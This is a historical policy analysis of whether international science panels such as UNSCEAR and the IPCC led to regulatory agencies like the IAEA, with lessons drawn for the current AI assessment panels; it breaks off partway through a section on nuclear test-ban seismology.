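# Scientific assessment bodies as forerunners of international regulatory agencies: the record since 1955 and the two AI panels

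## What assessment bodies and regulatory agencies do, and how one could lead to the other

Governments that face a new danger often ask an international group of scientists to assess it before they agree on how to control it. The United Nations General Assembly did this for atomic radiation in 1955, when it set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988 and a similar platform for biodiversity, IPBES, in 2012. Artificial intelligence now has two such bodies. One, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the General Assembly established in August 2025.

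All of these are assessment bodies, standing groups of experts that review and judge existing evidence for governments but cannot make or enforce rules. A regulatory agency is a permanent international organization with its own staff and budget that sets standards or holds operational powers. Operational powers are the authority to act directly on states or firms, for instance by collecting data it is entitled to, running monitoring equipment, inspecting, licensing or sanctioning. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants.

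Does an agency with powers tend to follow an international science panel, and does it follow because of the panel's work? This is now a practical question for AI. In September 2026 the UN Panel issued its first thematic brief, on AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The historical record is less clear than analogies with earlier panels suggest, so these two events may not be the start of a familiar sequence.

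### From assessing evidence to enforcing rules

International bodies that deal with dangerous technologies do five rather different jobs, and each asks more of governments than the one before.

| Function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | Judging what the existing evidence shows | UNSCEAR estimates the cancer risk from a given dose of radiation |
| Setting standards | Writing limits or procedures for others to follow | IAEA standards cap the dose a nuclear worker may receive in a year |
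| Monitoring | Collecting data continuously, usually from a distance | Seismic stations around the world record tremors that could come from a nuclear test |
| Inspecting | Sending people to a site to check it | IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material at a plant and compare it with what the state declared |
| Enforcing | Imposing a cost on those who break the rules | The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006 over its nuclear programme |

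A government gives up very little by letting scientists summarise the literature, and a good deal more by letting foreign officials into a plant. Setting standards falls in between. A body that only publishes standards counts as an agency in the sense used above, but it cannot make states follow them. Operational powers start with monitoring. Even the IAEA does not perform every function, since its board can report a state to the Security Council but the Council decides on sanctions. People who ask for "an agency" for AI may therefore want quite different things, so it is useful to ask which functions they want it to perform.

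Most of the AI literature treats assessment bodies and regulatory agencies separately. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, with separate ones for scientific consensus-building and enforcement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also puts the IPCC and the IAEA in separate models.

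Assessment and regulation are often kept separate deliberately. UNSCEAR evaluates radiation and its effects, and leaves it to bodies such as the IAEA to turn the findings into standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that this division protects scientists from political pressure and so makes governments more willing to believe them. The argument is plausible, but its support comes from bodies that kept the functions apart, with no comparison against a body that combined them. If it is right, a panel that seemed likely to become an agency could lose governments' trust before it gained any power, because they trusted it for its lack of power.

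### Three routes from panel to agency

A panel can lead to an agency without becoming one. This report calls a body a forerunner if it came before an agency and helped to cause or shape it. A body can be a forerunner in three ways.

In conversion, governments give the assessment body itself operational powers. Its scientists, who previously reviewed other people's data, gain the right to demand data or send inspectors.

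In the blueprint route, the experts design or test the systems that a later agency runs. They might work out how many measuring stations a treaty would need and where to put them, and run a trial. The expert group may dissolve once the agency exists.

In persuasion, the experts' findings lead governments to want rules or an agency, but the experts take no part in designing them.

Four kinds of evidence help to distinguish these three routes from one another and from coincidence. One is the order of events. The relevant date is the start of negotiations on the agency, because an agency can take years to open after diplomats have settled what it will do. A scientific report published between the settlement and the opening cannot have influenced the settlement, however well it fits the agency's purpose.

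Another clue to the route taken is who wrote the agency's founding text. In a conversion, the records should clearly show that the governments overseeing the panel amended its mandate and that the same secretariat carried on with new duties. With a blueprint, one would expect members of the expert group to have helped draft the text, or delegations to have worked from the group's papers. With persuasion, one would expect neither, and the drafters may be lawyers and diplomats who never met a panel member.

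The content of that text is also evidence. If a treaty carries over the experts' measurement methods, thresholds or lists of equipment, the case for a blueprint is strong, because such details are too specific to arise twice by chance. Persuasion is harder to show, since a preamble may cite a scientific report only out of courtesy. Better evidence would be a government that opposed rules before the report, supported them after it, and gave the report as its reason in papers not meant for the public.

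The last test, and by far the hardest, is whether the agency would have been created anyway. The historian has to look for rival causes, such as an accident, a war, a commercial interest or a bargain between great powers, and for earlier proposals of the same agency. The test matters less for a group that drew up the blueprint, which remains a forerunner even if governments had already resolved to build something, because it shaped what they built. It matters more when a group is said to have persuaded governments, because that claim assumes the group's findings created the demand for an agency. If the demand already existed, the claim is wrong, or must be weakened to say that the findings brought the agency forward by some years.

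Persuasion is the route from assessment body to regulatory agency that is easiest to assert and hardest to prove, and hopes for the AI panels rest mostly on it.

### Why the order of events proves little

In an invented case, a solvent leaks from a battery factory and poisons a river that runs through four countries. Within three months the four governments appoint a panel of toxicologists. Five years later they open a river agency whose inspectors can enter any factory on the banks. Because the panel came first, a textbook might well present it as the origin of the agency.

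In a more detailed version of this example, the two downstream countries circulated a draft charter for the agency a week after the leak. The upstream countries refused it for four years, then signed when their neighbours offered them cheap electricity. The toxicologists' report confirmed what everyone already believed, and the negotiators hardly used it. The leak caused both bodies, and the panel came first because a few letters are enough to appoint twelve toxicologists, whereas a treaty takes years.

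Governments can generally set up a panel more quickly and with less political difficulty than an agency, so panels would tend to come first even if they had no effect on agencies. A panel may also delay an agency, because a government that wants to put off regulation can call for more study. The agency then still follows the panel, but later than it would have without one.

Sometimes officials set up an expert body because they already want an agency. On 12 June 2023 Guterres said that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA and that he intended to create a high-level advisory body to prepare possible initiatives, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). If such an agency is ever created, a chronology alone would show that the experts came first, but not that the official who convened them had wanted the agency before they met.

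### An "IPCC for AI" and an "IAEA for AI"

Both analogies became common in 2023, but the climate one is older. President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he presented France's national AI strategy. France and Canada took up the idea in a joint statement that June and announced the panel's mandate in December at a conference of the G7 group of rich democracies. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) and the Prime Minister of Canada's text of the mandate set out these steps. The plan later became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum. A United Nations University article defended the original plan by arguing that the IPCC had been the foundation for "designing, implementing, and enforcing" climate governance up to the Paris Agreement. The IPCC has never enforced anything,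 so this argument already treats a panel's reports and the later use of power as stages of one process.

*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), a short statement by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did much to popularise the nuclear analogy. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. As steps towards it, they proposed that companies voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require and that individual countries then put them into law, but they did not include a science panel in this sequence.

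Guterres soon combined the two analogies. In July 2023, he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the IPCC. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, the civil aviation body sets standards for air travel, and the IPCC reviews scientific papers, so naming all three as models left the new entity's function unclear.

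The climate analogy returned that October, in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and had to know what they were regulating before they regulated it. The proposed panel would not make policy proposals. A week later Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that without a shared understanding of the risks countries "cannot hope to work together to address them", and he also took the IPCC as his model. The next day Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version of the panel plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, whose signatories included Dario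 Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman and his colleagues wanted the panel to avoid acquiring regulatory authority, but they described its work as purely fact-finding "initially" and hoped that success "could pave the way for further cooperation".

The argument for seeing a panel of this kind as a step towards inspectors is that states will not submit to intrusive checks on a danger they do not agree exists. They do not yet agree on AI, and a trusted panel can bring them closer to agreement, so the panel has to come first. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) makes the general point using the history of climate change, which it takes to suggest that a shared, science-based picture is "an important first step toward collective action". Mulgan and others, whose 2023 plan for a global AI observatory Maas and Villalobos describe,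 expected such a body to lay the ground for more serious regulation. The argument also responds to a common complaint about the nuclear analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found critics objecting that nothing in AI has produced the consensus that the bombing of Hiroshima produced in 1945. On the panel-first view, years of reports might gradually build a similar consensus.

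This is an argument for persuasion. Hardly anyone proposes conversion, and Suleyman and colleagues explicitly advise against it. But agreement on facts may not lead to agreement on powers. Two governments can accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about whose laboratories inspectors should enter first. Persuasion may also take a long time. Maas and Villalobos report Roberts's objection that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC, so a new AI panel may resemble those early efforts more than the IPCC itself. The case for starting with a panel can also serve people who want less regulation as well as those who want more. Suleyman and Schmidt introduced theirs with a warning against charging into "over-regulating".

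The nuclear comparison is still in use. In September 2026, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

### Five cases and no reliable rate

Three historical cases are relevant because writers on AI often name the bodies involved: the IPCC, IPBES, and UNSCEAR together with the IAEA. Two more are relevant because scientific work preceded binding agreements. A group of seismologists worked for years on detecting underground explosions before states agreed a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and assessments of the ozone layer came before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals.

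The five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. If two of them had led to an agency, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 5% to about 85%, even if the five were a random sample of all international science panels. They are not a random sample, because the seismologists and the ozone scientists are included for what came after their work, which biases the set towards success. Choosing famous panels adds another bias, since people rarely draw analogies with panels they have forgotten. Velasco and colleagues recall one forgotten panel, an assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 with more than 400 experts. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected its final report.

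The cases are also not independent. Velasco and colleagues describe the IPCC as building on UNSCEAR's example, so their shared lack of powers may reflect imitation as much as any general rule about how panels develop. Hatz relays two related cautions from people who study nuclear history, that the past offers no direct counterfactuals and that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one. Five cases can show whether a route has ever worked and what else had to be in place when it did, but not how likely it is to work for the next panel.

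## UNSCEAR and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953 to 1963

When the General Assembly created UNSCEAR in December 1955, governments had already spent 21 months discussing a statute for the IAEA, which came into being in July 1957. In *Living in a Nuclear World*, edited by Bensaude-Vincent, Boudia and Sato, the historian Nestor Herran calls UNSCEAR the first international institution devoted to regulating nuclear affairs, and points out that it predated the IAEA. But because talks on the agency began before the committee existed, the nuclear case is weaker evidence that science panels lead to agencies than the opening dates suggest.

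The two bodies also dealt with different problems. Governments wanted the agency so that more countries could have reactors without getting the bomb. They wanted, or at least accepted, the committee because bomb tests were scattering radioactive fallout over people far away.

| Date | The agency | The radiation committee |
|---|---|---|
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes an agency to the General Assembly (8 December) | |
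| March 1954 | The United States gives the Soviet ambassador an outline of a statute (19 March) | Fallout from the American Bravo test reaches inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat |
| April 1954 | | Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, calls for a "standstill" on tests |
| December 1954 | The General Assembly endorses the proposal unanimously (4 December) | |
| Early 1955 | Eight governments start negotiating a draft statute | |
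| July 1955 | The Soviet Union agrees to join the talks (18 July) | |
| December 1955 | | The General Assembly creates UNSCEAR by resolution 913 (X) (3 December) |
| February to April 1956 | Twelve governments settle most of the Statute | The committee holds its first session (14 to 23 March) |
| October 1956 | An international conference approves the Statute (23 October) | |
| July 1957 | The Statute enters into force (29 July) | |
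| 1958 | | The committee publishes its first full report |

The agency's dates come from Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the agency published for its fortieth anniversary. David Fischer helped to negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency for 24 years, so he had some reason to think well of the result. He dates the resolution that created UNSCEAR to 1954, a year too early. The error doesn't affect the argument, because Eisenhower had proposed the agency in 1953. The committee's entire first session also took place during the eight weeks when twelve governments were working out the Statute in Washington, and its first full report came two years after they had finished.

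### Where the agency came from

Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The aim was to gradually reduce the weapon stockpiles. Fischer calls this a technical fix and argues that no such fix could shrink the arsenals until the superpowers had decided to shrink them. The pledges support his argument. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

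Calls for nuclear inspectors predated Eisenhower's speech. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspecting national programmes would not be enough, and that an international authority should own or run every plant that could make bomb material and license and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding that the authority should be able to punish violators without a great-power veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and in 1947 proposed a milder system of reporting and inspection, which the United States and its allies thought inadequate. The UN commission responsible for the talks ended its work in 1949 after 200 sessions.

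Governments had argued about nuclear inspectors for nearly ten years before UNSCEAR existed, so the committee played no part in creating the demand for an agency.

Throughout this history, scientists advised and lobbied within their own countries. In June 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of physicists from the American bomb project, led by James Franck, pressed for an international agreement or agency to prevent the weapon's further use. Nobody had appointed them to review the evidence for several governments.

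Diplomats and lawyers did most of the drafting of the Statute. The Soviet Union rejected the American outline of March 1954 and insisted on a ban on nuclear weapons first. On 1 May the United States replied that it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. Britain produced a first draft that December, and the United States soon revised it. The two then negotiated a common text with France and with Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, which were included because they produced uranium. The Soviet Union later agreed to take part and joined the group in February 1956, along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The enlarged group kept the structure of the eight-nation draft.

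The agency's inspection rules did not come from a scientific assessment either. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Fischer reports that the United States proposed the detailed procedures and modelled them on the bilateral agreements it was then signing with countries that wanted American nuclear help. Experts from six governments met in 1955 to discuss the technical side of safeguards, but neither superpower was ready to offer a concrete scheme.

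One scientific event did help the agency, by persuading governments of nuclear technology's benefits. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, with some 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 papers. The conference convinced many governments that nuclear electricity was feasible, which made them more interested in an agency that might supply them with fuel and reactors.

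The negotiators gave less thought to the dangers. Early in the talks the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that Eisenhower's plan would spread stockpiles of weapon-grade material around the world. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, doubted this, and Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to him that Molotov was the better informed of the two. When the Soviets later asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that ways could be found. According to Fischer, American negotiators seriously faced the conflict between promoting nuclear technology and controlling it only while preparing for the conference of 1956, more than two years after they had begun arguing for the agency.

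The IAEA case counts against the argument that states will accept inspectors only after a trusted panel has brought them to agree on the danger. Governments approved the agency's powers without a shared assessment of how easily a country could turn civilian reactors to military use. But they already knew, without a panel, what a nuclear weapon could do to a city. The case shows that governments can agree on a danger without an assessment body, but it provides little evidence about dangers on which they still disagree.

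### What the IAEA may do

Article XII of the Statute gives the agency operational powers. It may examine the design of a plant, require the operator to keep records, and call for reports. It may approve the way a state reprocesses spent fuel, and can require the state to deposit with the agency any plutonium beyond what its reactors need. Under safeguards, its inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with the material.

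If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who has to tell the Board of Governors, a council of member states. The Board can order the state to comply, and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also impose a few penalties, such as withdrawing the agency's help. This concentrated power in the Board, and at the 1956 conference the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate the states they assisted.

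These powers have a large gap. A state that joins the IAEA is legally obliged only to pay its share of the costs. Safeguards apply only if it accepts nuclear assistance from the agency, if it and its supplier ask the agency to check their deal, or if it volunteers. Thailand proposed the clause on volunteering, apparently at American prompting, and some delegates found it naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on their nuclear material.

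In the intervening decade, the agency was slow to use the powers it had on paper. It appointed its first head of safeguards in July 1958. The Soviet Union and its allies delayed the first safeguards agreement, with Japan, in 1959, and the Board approved a general safeguards system only in January 1961. In their chapter in Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, Angela Creager and Maria Rentetzi conclude that the IAEA did not consolidate its authority over inspections until the 1968 treaty.

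Creager and Rentetzi also describe the one case in which radiation protection helped the inspectors. In its early years the agency used the word "safeguards" for both health protection and checks on weapons. Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian physicist who advised the first Director General, wrote that states would get only inconvenience from control on its own. He recommended making it attractive by combining it with services they wanted, and advice on handling radioactive materials safely was one such service. By 1961 the agency had separated the two meanings again. The episode suggests that help with safety can make inspection easier to accept, though UNSCEAR played no part in it.

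The agency's role usually grew in response to failures. Fischer notes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance except when things went badly. They strengthened safeguards in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, and the agency's safety work in response to the accidents at Three Mile Island and especially Chernobyl.

### A committee to study fallout

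UNSCEAR's history starts with the Bravo test of March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. It had miscalculated the bomb's effects, and fallout reached the people of nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. A Japanese campaign against nuclear weapons later collected more than 35 million signatures. In April 1954 Nehru asked for a standstill agreement on testing and said that Asia always seemed to be nearest to these experiments.

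American authorities tried to reassure the public. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, declared that the fallout from Bravo was far below any level that could harm people, animals or crops. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how such statements drove even scientists who had worked closely with the commission to challenge it in public.

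The question then moved to the United Nations. India wanted all nuclear explosions to stop at once, and Sweden also wanted the organization to take up the effects of radiation. The scientific committees of UNESCO, the UN's body for education and science, might also have started work on fallout by themselves. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the United Nations, argued that the United States should sponsor a study itself. According to Fischer, Washington proposed a committee on radiation and health to deflect the Indian proposal. The General Assembly approved the committee unanimously.

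Resolution 913 (X) gave the committee the narrow task of gathering the measurements and studies that governments chose to send it, judging how useful they were, recommending common methods for taking samples and counting radiation, and reporting in 1958. The committee could not demand data or visit a test site, and its task did not include advising on whether tests should continue.

The choice of members limited UNSCEAR further. The fifteen states were Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and each government named its own scientist. All three countries then testing nuclear weapons had a seat, so none of them would be judged by a body it did not belong to. India and Japan, the loudest critics of the tests, were also members. But only the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia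 belonged to the Soviet bloc, so any motion that embarrassed Washington would need six votes besides theirs for a majority.

*From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013), an abstract for a history of science congress, describes how states used diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques to try to control the committee's scientific debate and public image. It also describes scientists forming an international network with "pretensions of objectivity and political independence", a more sceptical phrase than those in the committee's own tributes.

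Ten of the fifteen states were also among the twelve writing the IAEA Statute in the same months. They could have given the study of radiation to the new agency, whose draft Statute already covered nuclear safety standards, but chose not to. According to Fischer, the West held that fallout came from military activity and was therefore outside the remit of an agency for peaceful uses of atomic energy. Some of the separation between assessment and regulation that writers now admire in UNSCEAR began as a way of protecting weapons programmes from the regulator.

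### The 1958 report and Lodge's telegram

UNSCEAR had no measuring stations of its own, so for its first report it relied on data from about 350 stations around the world. Most of these belonged to an American network with military roots, including 122 that the US Weather Bureau coordinated. From these data the committee drew the first global map of strontium-90 from fallout. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bone, where it continues to emit radiation. Herran, in his chapter in Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, treats this as the first open international effort to monitor radioactivity in the environment. Until then, intelligence services had done most of the monitoring, sampling the air to learn about other countries' nuclear tests.

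The US State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret message that Lodge sent from New York in May 1958 after reading a draft of the report, gives a good idea of what American officials saw in it. Lodge acknowledged that, on the committee's figures, the hazards from testing were only a fraction of those from medical and natural radiation, but he did not think this would reassure anybody. The draft also said that even the smallest doses were liable to cause genetic damage and perhaps harm the exposed person, and that children and embryos were probably especially sensitive. It said that people who ate mostly rice might receive five times the dose to their bone marrow that milk drinkers did. Lodge told his superiors that this meant Asians might receive five times the dose of Americans and British.

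He also passed on estimates of what would happen each year if tests continued, under the draft's most pessimistic assumptions.

| Harm | Cases per year in the May 1958 draft | Highest figure divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 2,000 to 30,000 | 15 |
| Bone tumours | 6,000 to 170,000 | about 28 |
| Major genetic defects | 1,000 to 120,000 | 120 |

Lodge marked these as tentative figures from a current draft, so they show what he expected to have to answer for rather than the committee's final findings. The wide ranges show that the committee could not estimate within a factor of a hundred how many children would inherit serious defects. Lodge saw that this uncertainty would not help his side, because critics would reply that any error should be on the side of safety.

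The Soviet Union pressed for the committee's report to call for an end to nuclear tests. The members rejected this ten to three, with two abstentions. Belgium had meanwhile drafted a milder paragraph, which the State Department considered the best it could get. The paragraph listed an end to contamination from nuclear explosions among the steps that would benefit human health. This was a judgement about health that left the decision to governments, but Lodge expected people inside and outside the United Nations to read it as a call to stop testing.

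He therefore advised that, if Washington was moving towards a suspension of tests, announcing it before the report came out was of "overriding importance". If not, Washington needed a reasonable answer that took the medical evidence seriously. He did not expect much from the argument that the defence of the West justified some radiation.

The telegram matters because Lodge had no reason to flatter the committee. He had favoured American sponsorship of it, and he now feared what it was about to publish. In his view, few of the facts were entirely new, and many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences. But the UN version lacked the Academy's qualifications about Western security, and he expected the UN's name to bring it worldwide attention and approval. If he was right, the committee's influence came less from new knowledge than from the UN's standing as publisher.

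### Did the reports lead to the 1963 test ban?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to an IAEA article for UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary, the committee's 1958 and 1962 reports "laid the scientific grounds" for the treaty. If so, the committee contributed to the treaty through persuasion.

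Some evidence supports the claim. The treaty let the superpowers keep testing underground, and they mostly did. It did little to slow the arms race but greatly reduced fallout, as one would expect if governments were responding to fear of fallout. Its preamble lists ending radioactive contamination of the environment among its aims. Lindee and colleagues, drawing on work by the historian Toshihiro Higuchi, also trace the treaty to the political consequences of the fallout debates. Lodge's private telegram is evidence that at least one senior official expected the first report to add to the pressure.

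But Lodge was making a forecast, and later events are harder to interpret. Eisenhower did offer to suspend tests in August 1958, soon after the report appeared, but only after the Conference of Experts in Geneva had concluded that violations of a ban could feasibly be detected. The suspension broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union and then the United States resumed testing, although both already had the committee's findings. The changes between 1961 and 1963 were mainly political. Fischer writes that the search for common ground on nuclear arms began after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the treaty was its first result.

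Verification offers another explanation for the treaty's scope. The parties could detect tests in the air from a distance, but a ban on underground tests would have raised the question of inspectors on Soviet soil. Limiting the treaty to the atmosphere, space and the sea allowed them to sign it without settling that question.

Several other groups were telling the public about fallout. The US National Academy published its own report in 1956. American citizens measured strontium-90 in milk and in children's teeth. The Japanese petitions began before UNSCEAR existed. Most of this pressure would have existed without the committee, although it would have lacked the UN's authority, which Lodge considered so important.

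Some historians go further and argue that the committee delayed a test ban. Herran, in Bensaude-Vincent and colleagues, cites Soraya Boudia, Jacob Hamblin and Higuchi on this point. Boudia sees the scientific committees of the period chiefly as a way for political leaders to restore public trust in nuclear activities. On this reading, from 1955 until 1958 a government facing a demand to stop testing could answer that a UN committee was looking into the matter. Washington proposed the committee to deflect the Indian demand, which supports this reading.

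The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different years. The committee probably took some pressure off the testing powers while it was working and put some back when it reported. The evidence cannot settle whether the net effect was to hasten or delay the treaty. It is safer to say that the reports gave an already widespread worry an official, international form, which made it harder to dismiss, than to say that they laid the ground for the treaty, which is too strong a claim.

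At most, the committee helped bring about the 1963 treaty, which set a rule but created no agency. The treaty had no secretariat or inspectorate, and each party monitored the others with its own instruments. France and China did not join, and China tested in the atmosphere until October 1980.

### From findings to safety rules

UNSCEAR has had a steadier influence on radiation exposure limits for workers and the public. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a voluntary body of scientists and physicians founded in 1928, uses UNSCEAR's estimates to recommend how much exposure is acceptable, and the IAEA bases its standards on those recommendations.

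The middle step requires both arithmetic and a decision about how much risk is worth taking. In 1950 the American, British and Canadian members of the ICRP wanted a limit for workers of 0.3 roentgen a week (the roentgen was then the unit of exposure). Two other members, Rolf Sievert of Sweden and a German colleague, argued for 0.1, but the larger group won.

In 1960, the ICRP and the IAEA agreed that the IAEA would produce the codes and the ICRP would supply the philosophy behind them (Creager and Rentetzi, in Bensaude-Vincent et al.). The IAEA already worked in roughly this way. Thirteen experts from ten countries produced its first technical publication, a December 1958 manual on the safe handling of radioisotopes. They gave detailed advice on handling, storage and waste, but deferred to the ICRP on what counted as a safe dose.

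States are free to ignore these standards. The IAEA can enforce them only in its own operations and in projects it assists, though this gives it some leverage over countries that need its help. When Ghana wanted small amounts of fissionable material through the agency in the early 1960s, it had to document that it met the health and safety standards. A rich country with its own reactors and fuel had no such reason to comply.

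Much of this arrangement was already in place when UNSCEAR joined it. The ICRP had been issuing recommendations for decades, and in 1957 it extended them from people who worked with radiation to whole populations. The IAEA's Statute of 1956 gave it the right to set safety standards. UNSCEAR added a regular, official international review of the evidence, which both bodies still use. Within the IAEA, the review informs the staff who write safety guidance. People who call for an IAEA for some other technology usually have in mind the inspectors who look for diverted plutonium, who have little use for UNSCEAR's estimates of cancer risk.

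In 2006 Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, praised UNSCEAR's reports as impartial and said they had prompted significant reductions in radiation exposure worldwide. Lindee and colleagues call this hyperbolic. They argue that radiation standards have always come partly from bargaining among states, industries and professions, and that the people exposed have usually had little say. This is a fair objection to "impartial", but it does not show that the reports had no effect, since people can bargain over evidence and still be influenced by it.

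### Sievert's plan for a single organization

UNSCEAR came close, on paper, to becoming more than an assessment body. Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist after whom the unit of radiation dose is named, wrote the plan. He chaired the ICRP from 1956 to 1962 and UNSCEAR from 1958 to 1960, so for two years he led both the main source of recommendations and the main assessment body.

Sievert had believed since the early 1950s that the ICRP, which had grown out of hospital radiology, was too small and too medical to deal with reactors and bomb tests. In 1953 he proposed an independent academy of radiation protection with up to sixty scientific members. It would do research and advise national authorities, but he stated that it would not be a regulator. The plan failed because he could not find the money, as did a revised plan in 1956 that added a worldwide system for measuring fallout.

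In April 1958 Sievert tried again with a new proposal, which he sent to Lauriston Taylor, an American physicist who had been prominent in the field as long as he had. It gave two options, leaving the existing bodies alone or merging the ICRP, its sister commission on radiation units and UNSCEAR into a specialized agency of the United Nations. Sievert preferred the merger. The new agency would have its own research laboratory and international monitoring service, and would be able to act quickly in a nuclear catastrophe. He wanted a starting fund of ten million dollars and about one million a year.

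This would have been a conversion, if a modest one, since Sievert did not ask for inspectors or for the power to impose limits.

Taylor turned it down. He thought that UNSCEAR, the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the IAEA were already competing to lead radiation protection, and that another organization would add to the confusion. He also pointed out that the IAEA wanted its own laboratory and monitoring service. The agency was planning a laboratory, which it opened at Seibersdorf near Vienna in 1961, and was negotiating with the World Meteorological Organization over the monitoring of radioactivity. Taylor preferred to leave the ICRP and the units commission under the international congress of radiologists. Sievert answered that the two commissions would soon lose their reputation if they kept working at their present scale, and that this was their last chance.

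Sievert never found enough money for his plan, or enough support among his colleagues. He did secure a Ford Foundation grant of about 70,000 dollars a year for five years, which kept the ICRP independent. His plan came too late, because by 1958 the IAEA already had a statute, a budget and a building, and had claimed the practical work that he wanted for the scientists. UNSCEAR played no part in the creation of the IAEA, but the IAEA was one of the main reasons UNSCEAR never acquired powers.

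UNSCEAR is still a separate committee that reports to the General Assembly. It is based in Vienna, like the IAEA, and has stayed small. In the early 2000s, Physics Today's *Radiation assessment at risk* reported that it had 21 member countries and that its budget for outside consultants had fallen from $180,000 to $52,000 over about a decade and was due to be halved. Its scientific secretary said it had become impossible to function. The IAEA and the ICRP were relying on UNSCEAR's data during this period. The committee's more lasting influence may have been on other panels. Herran suggests that it gave later institutions a model for collecting environmental data and judging what the data mean for human health.

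## The seismologists' group that designed the nuclear test ban's monitoring system

In July 1958, as UNSCEAR was finishing its first report on fallout, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect secret nuclear tests. Their Conference of Experts lasted seven weeks and produced a plan for a worldwide network of measuring stations, which governments never built. A second group of scientists began working on the problem in 1976 and continued for twenty years. Negotiators then used much of the group's design in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, and an organization in Vienna now runs the system.

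Both groups worked on verification, the use of agreed technical methods to check whether parties to an agreement comply with it. These scientists had to specify equipment, staff and procedures, whereas UNSCEAR only had to judge what radiation does to people, so their work is a good test of the blueprint route from panel to agency.

### The network of 1958

President Eisenhower proposed the conference in April 1958. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, arguing that a test ban was a political matter and not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the US State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. According to Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, many of the Western scientists did not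 realise at first that diplomats would negotiate from their conclusions.

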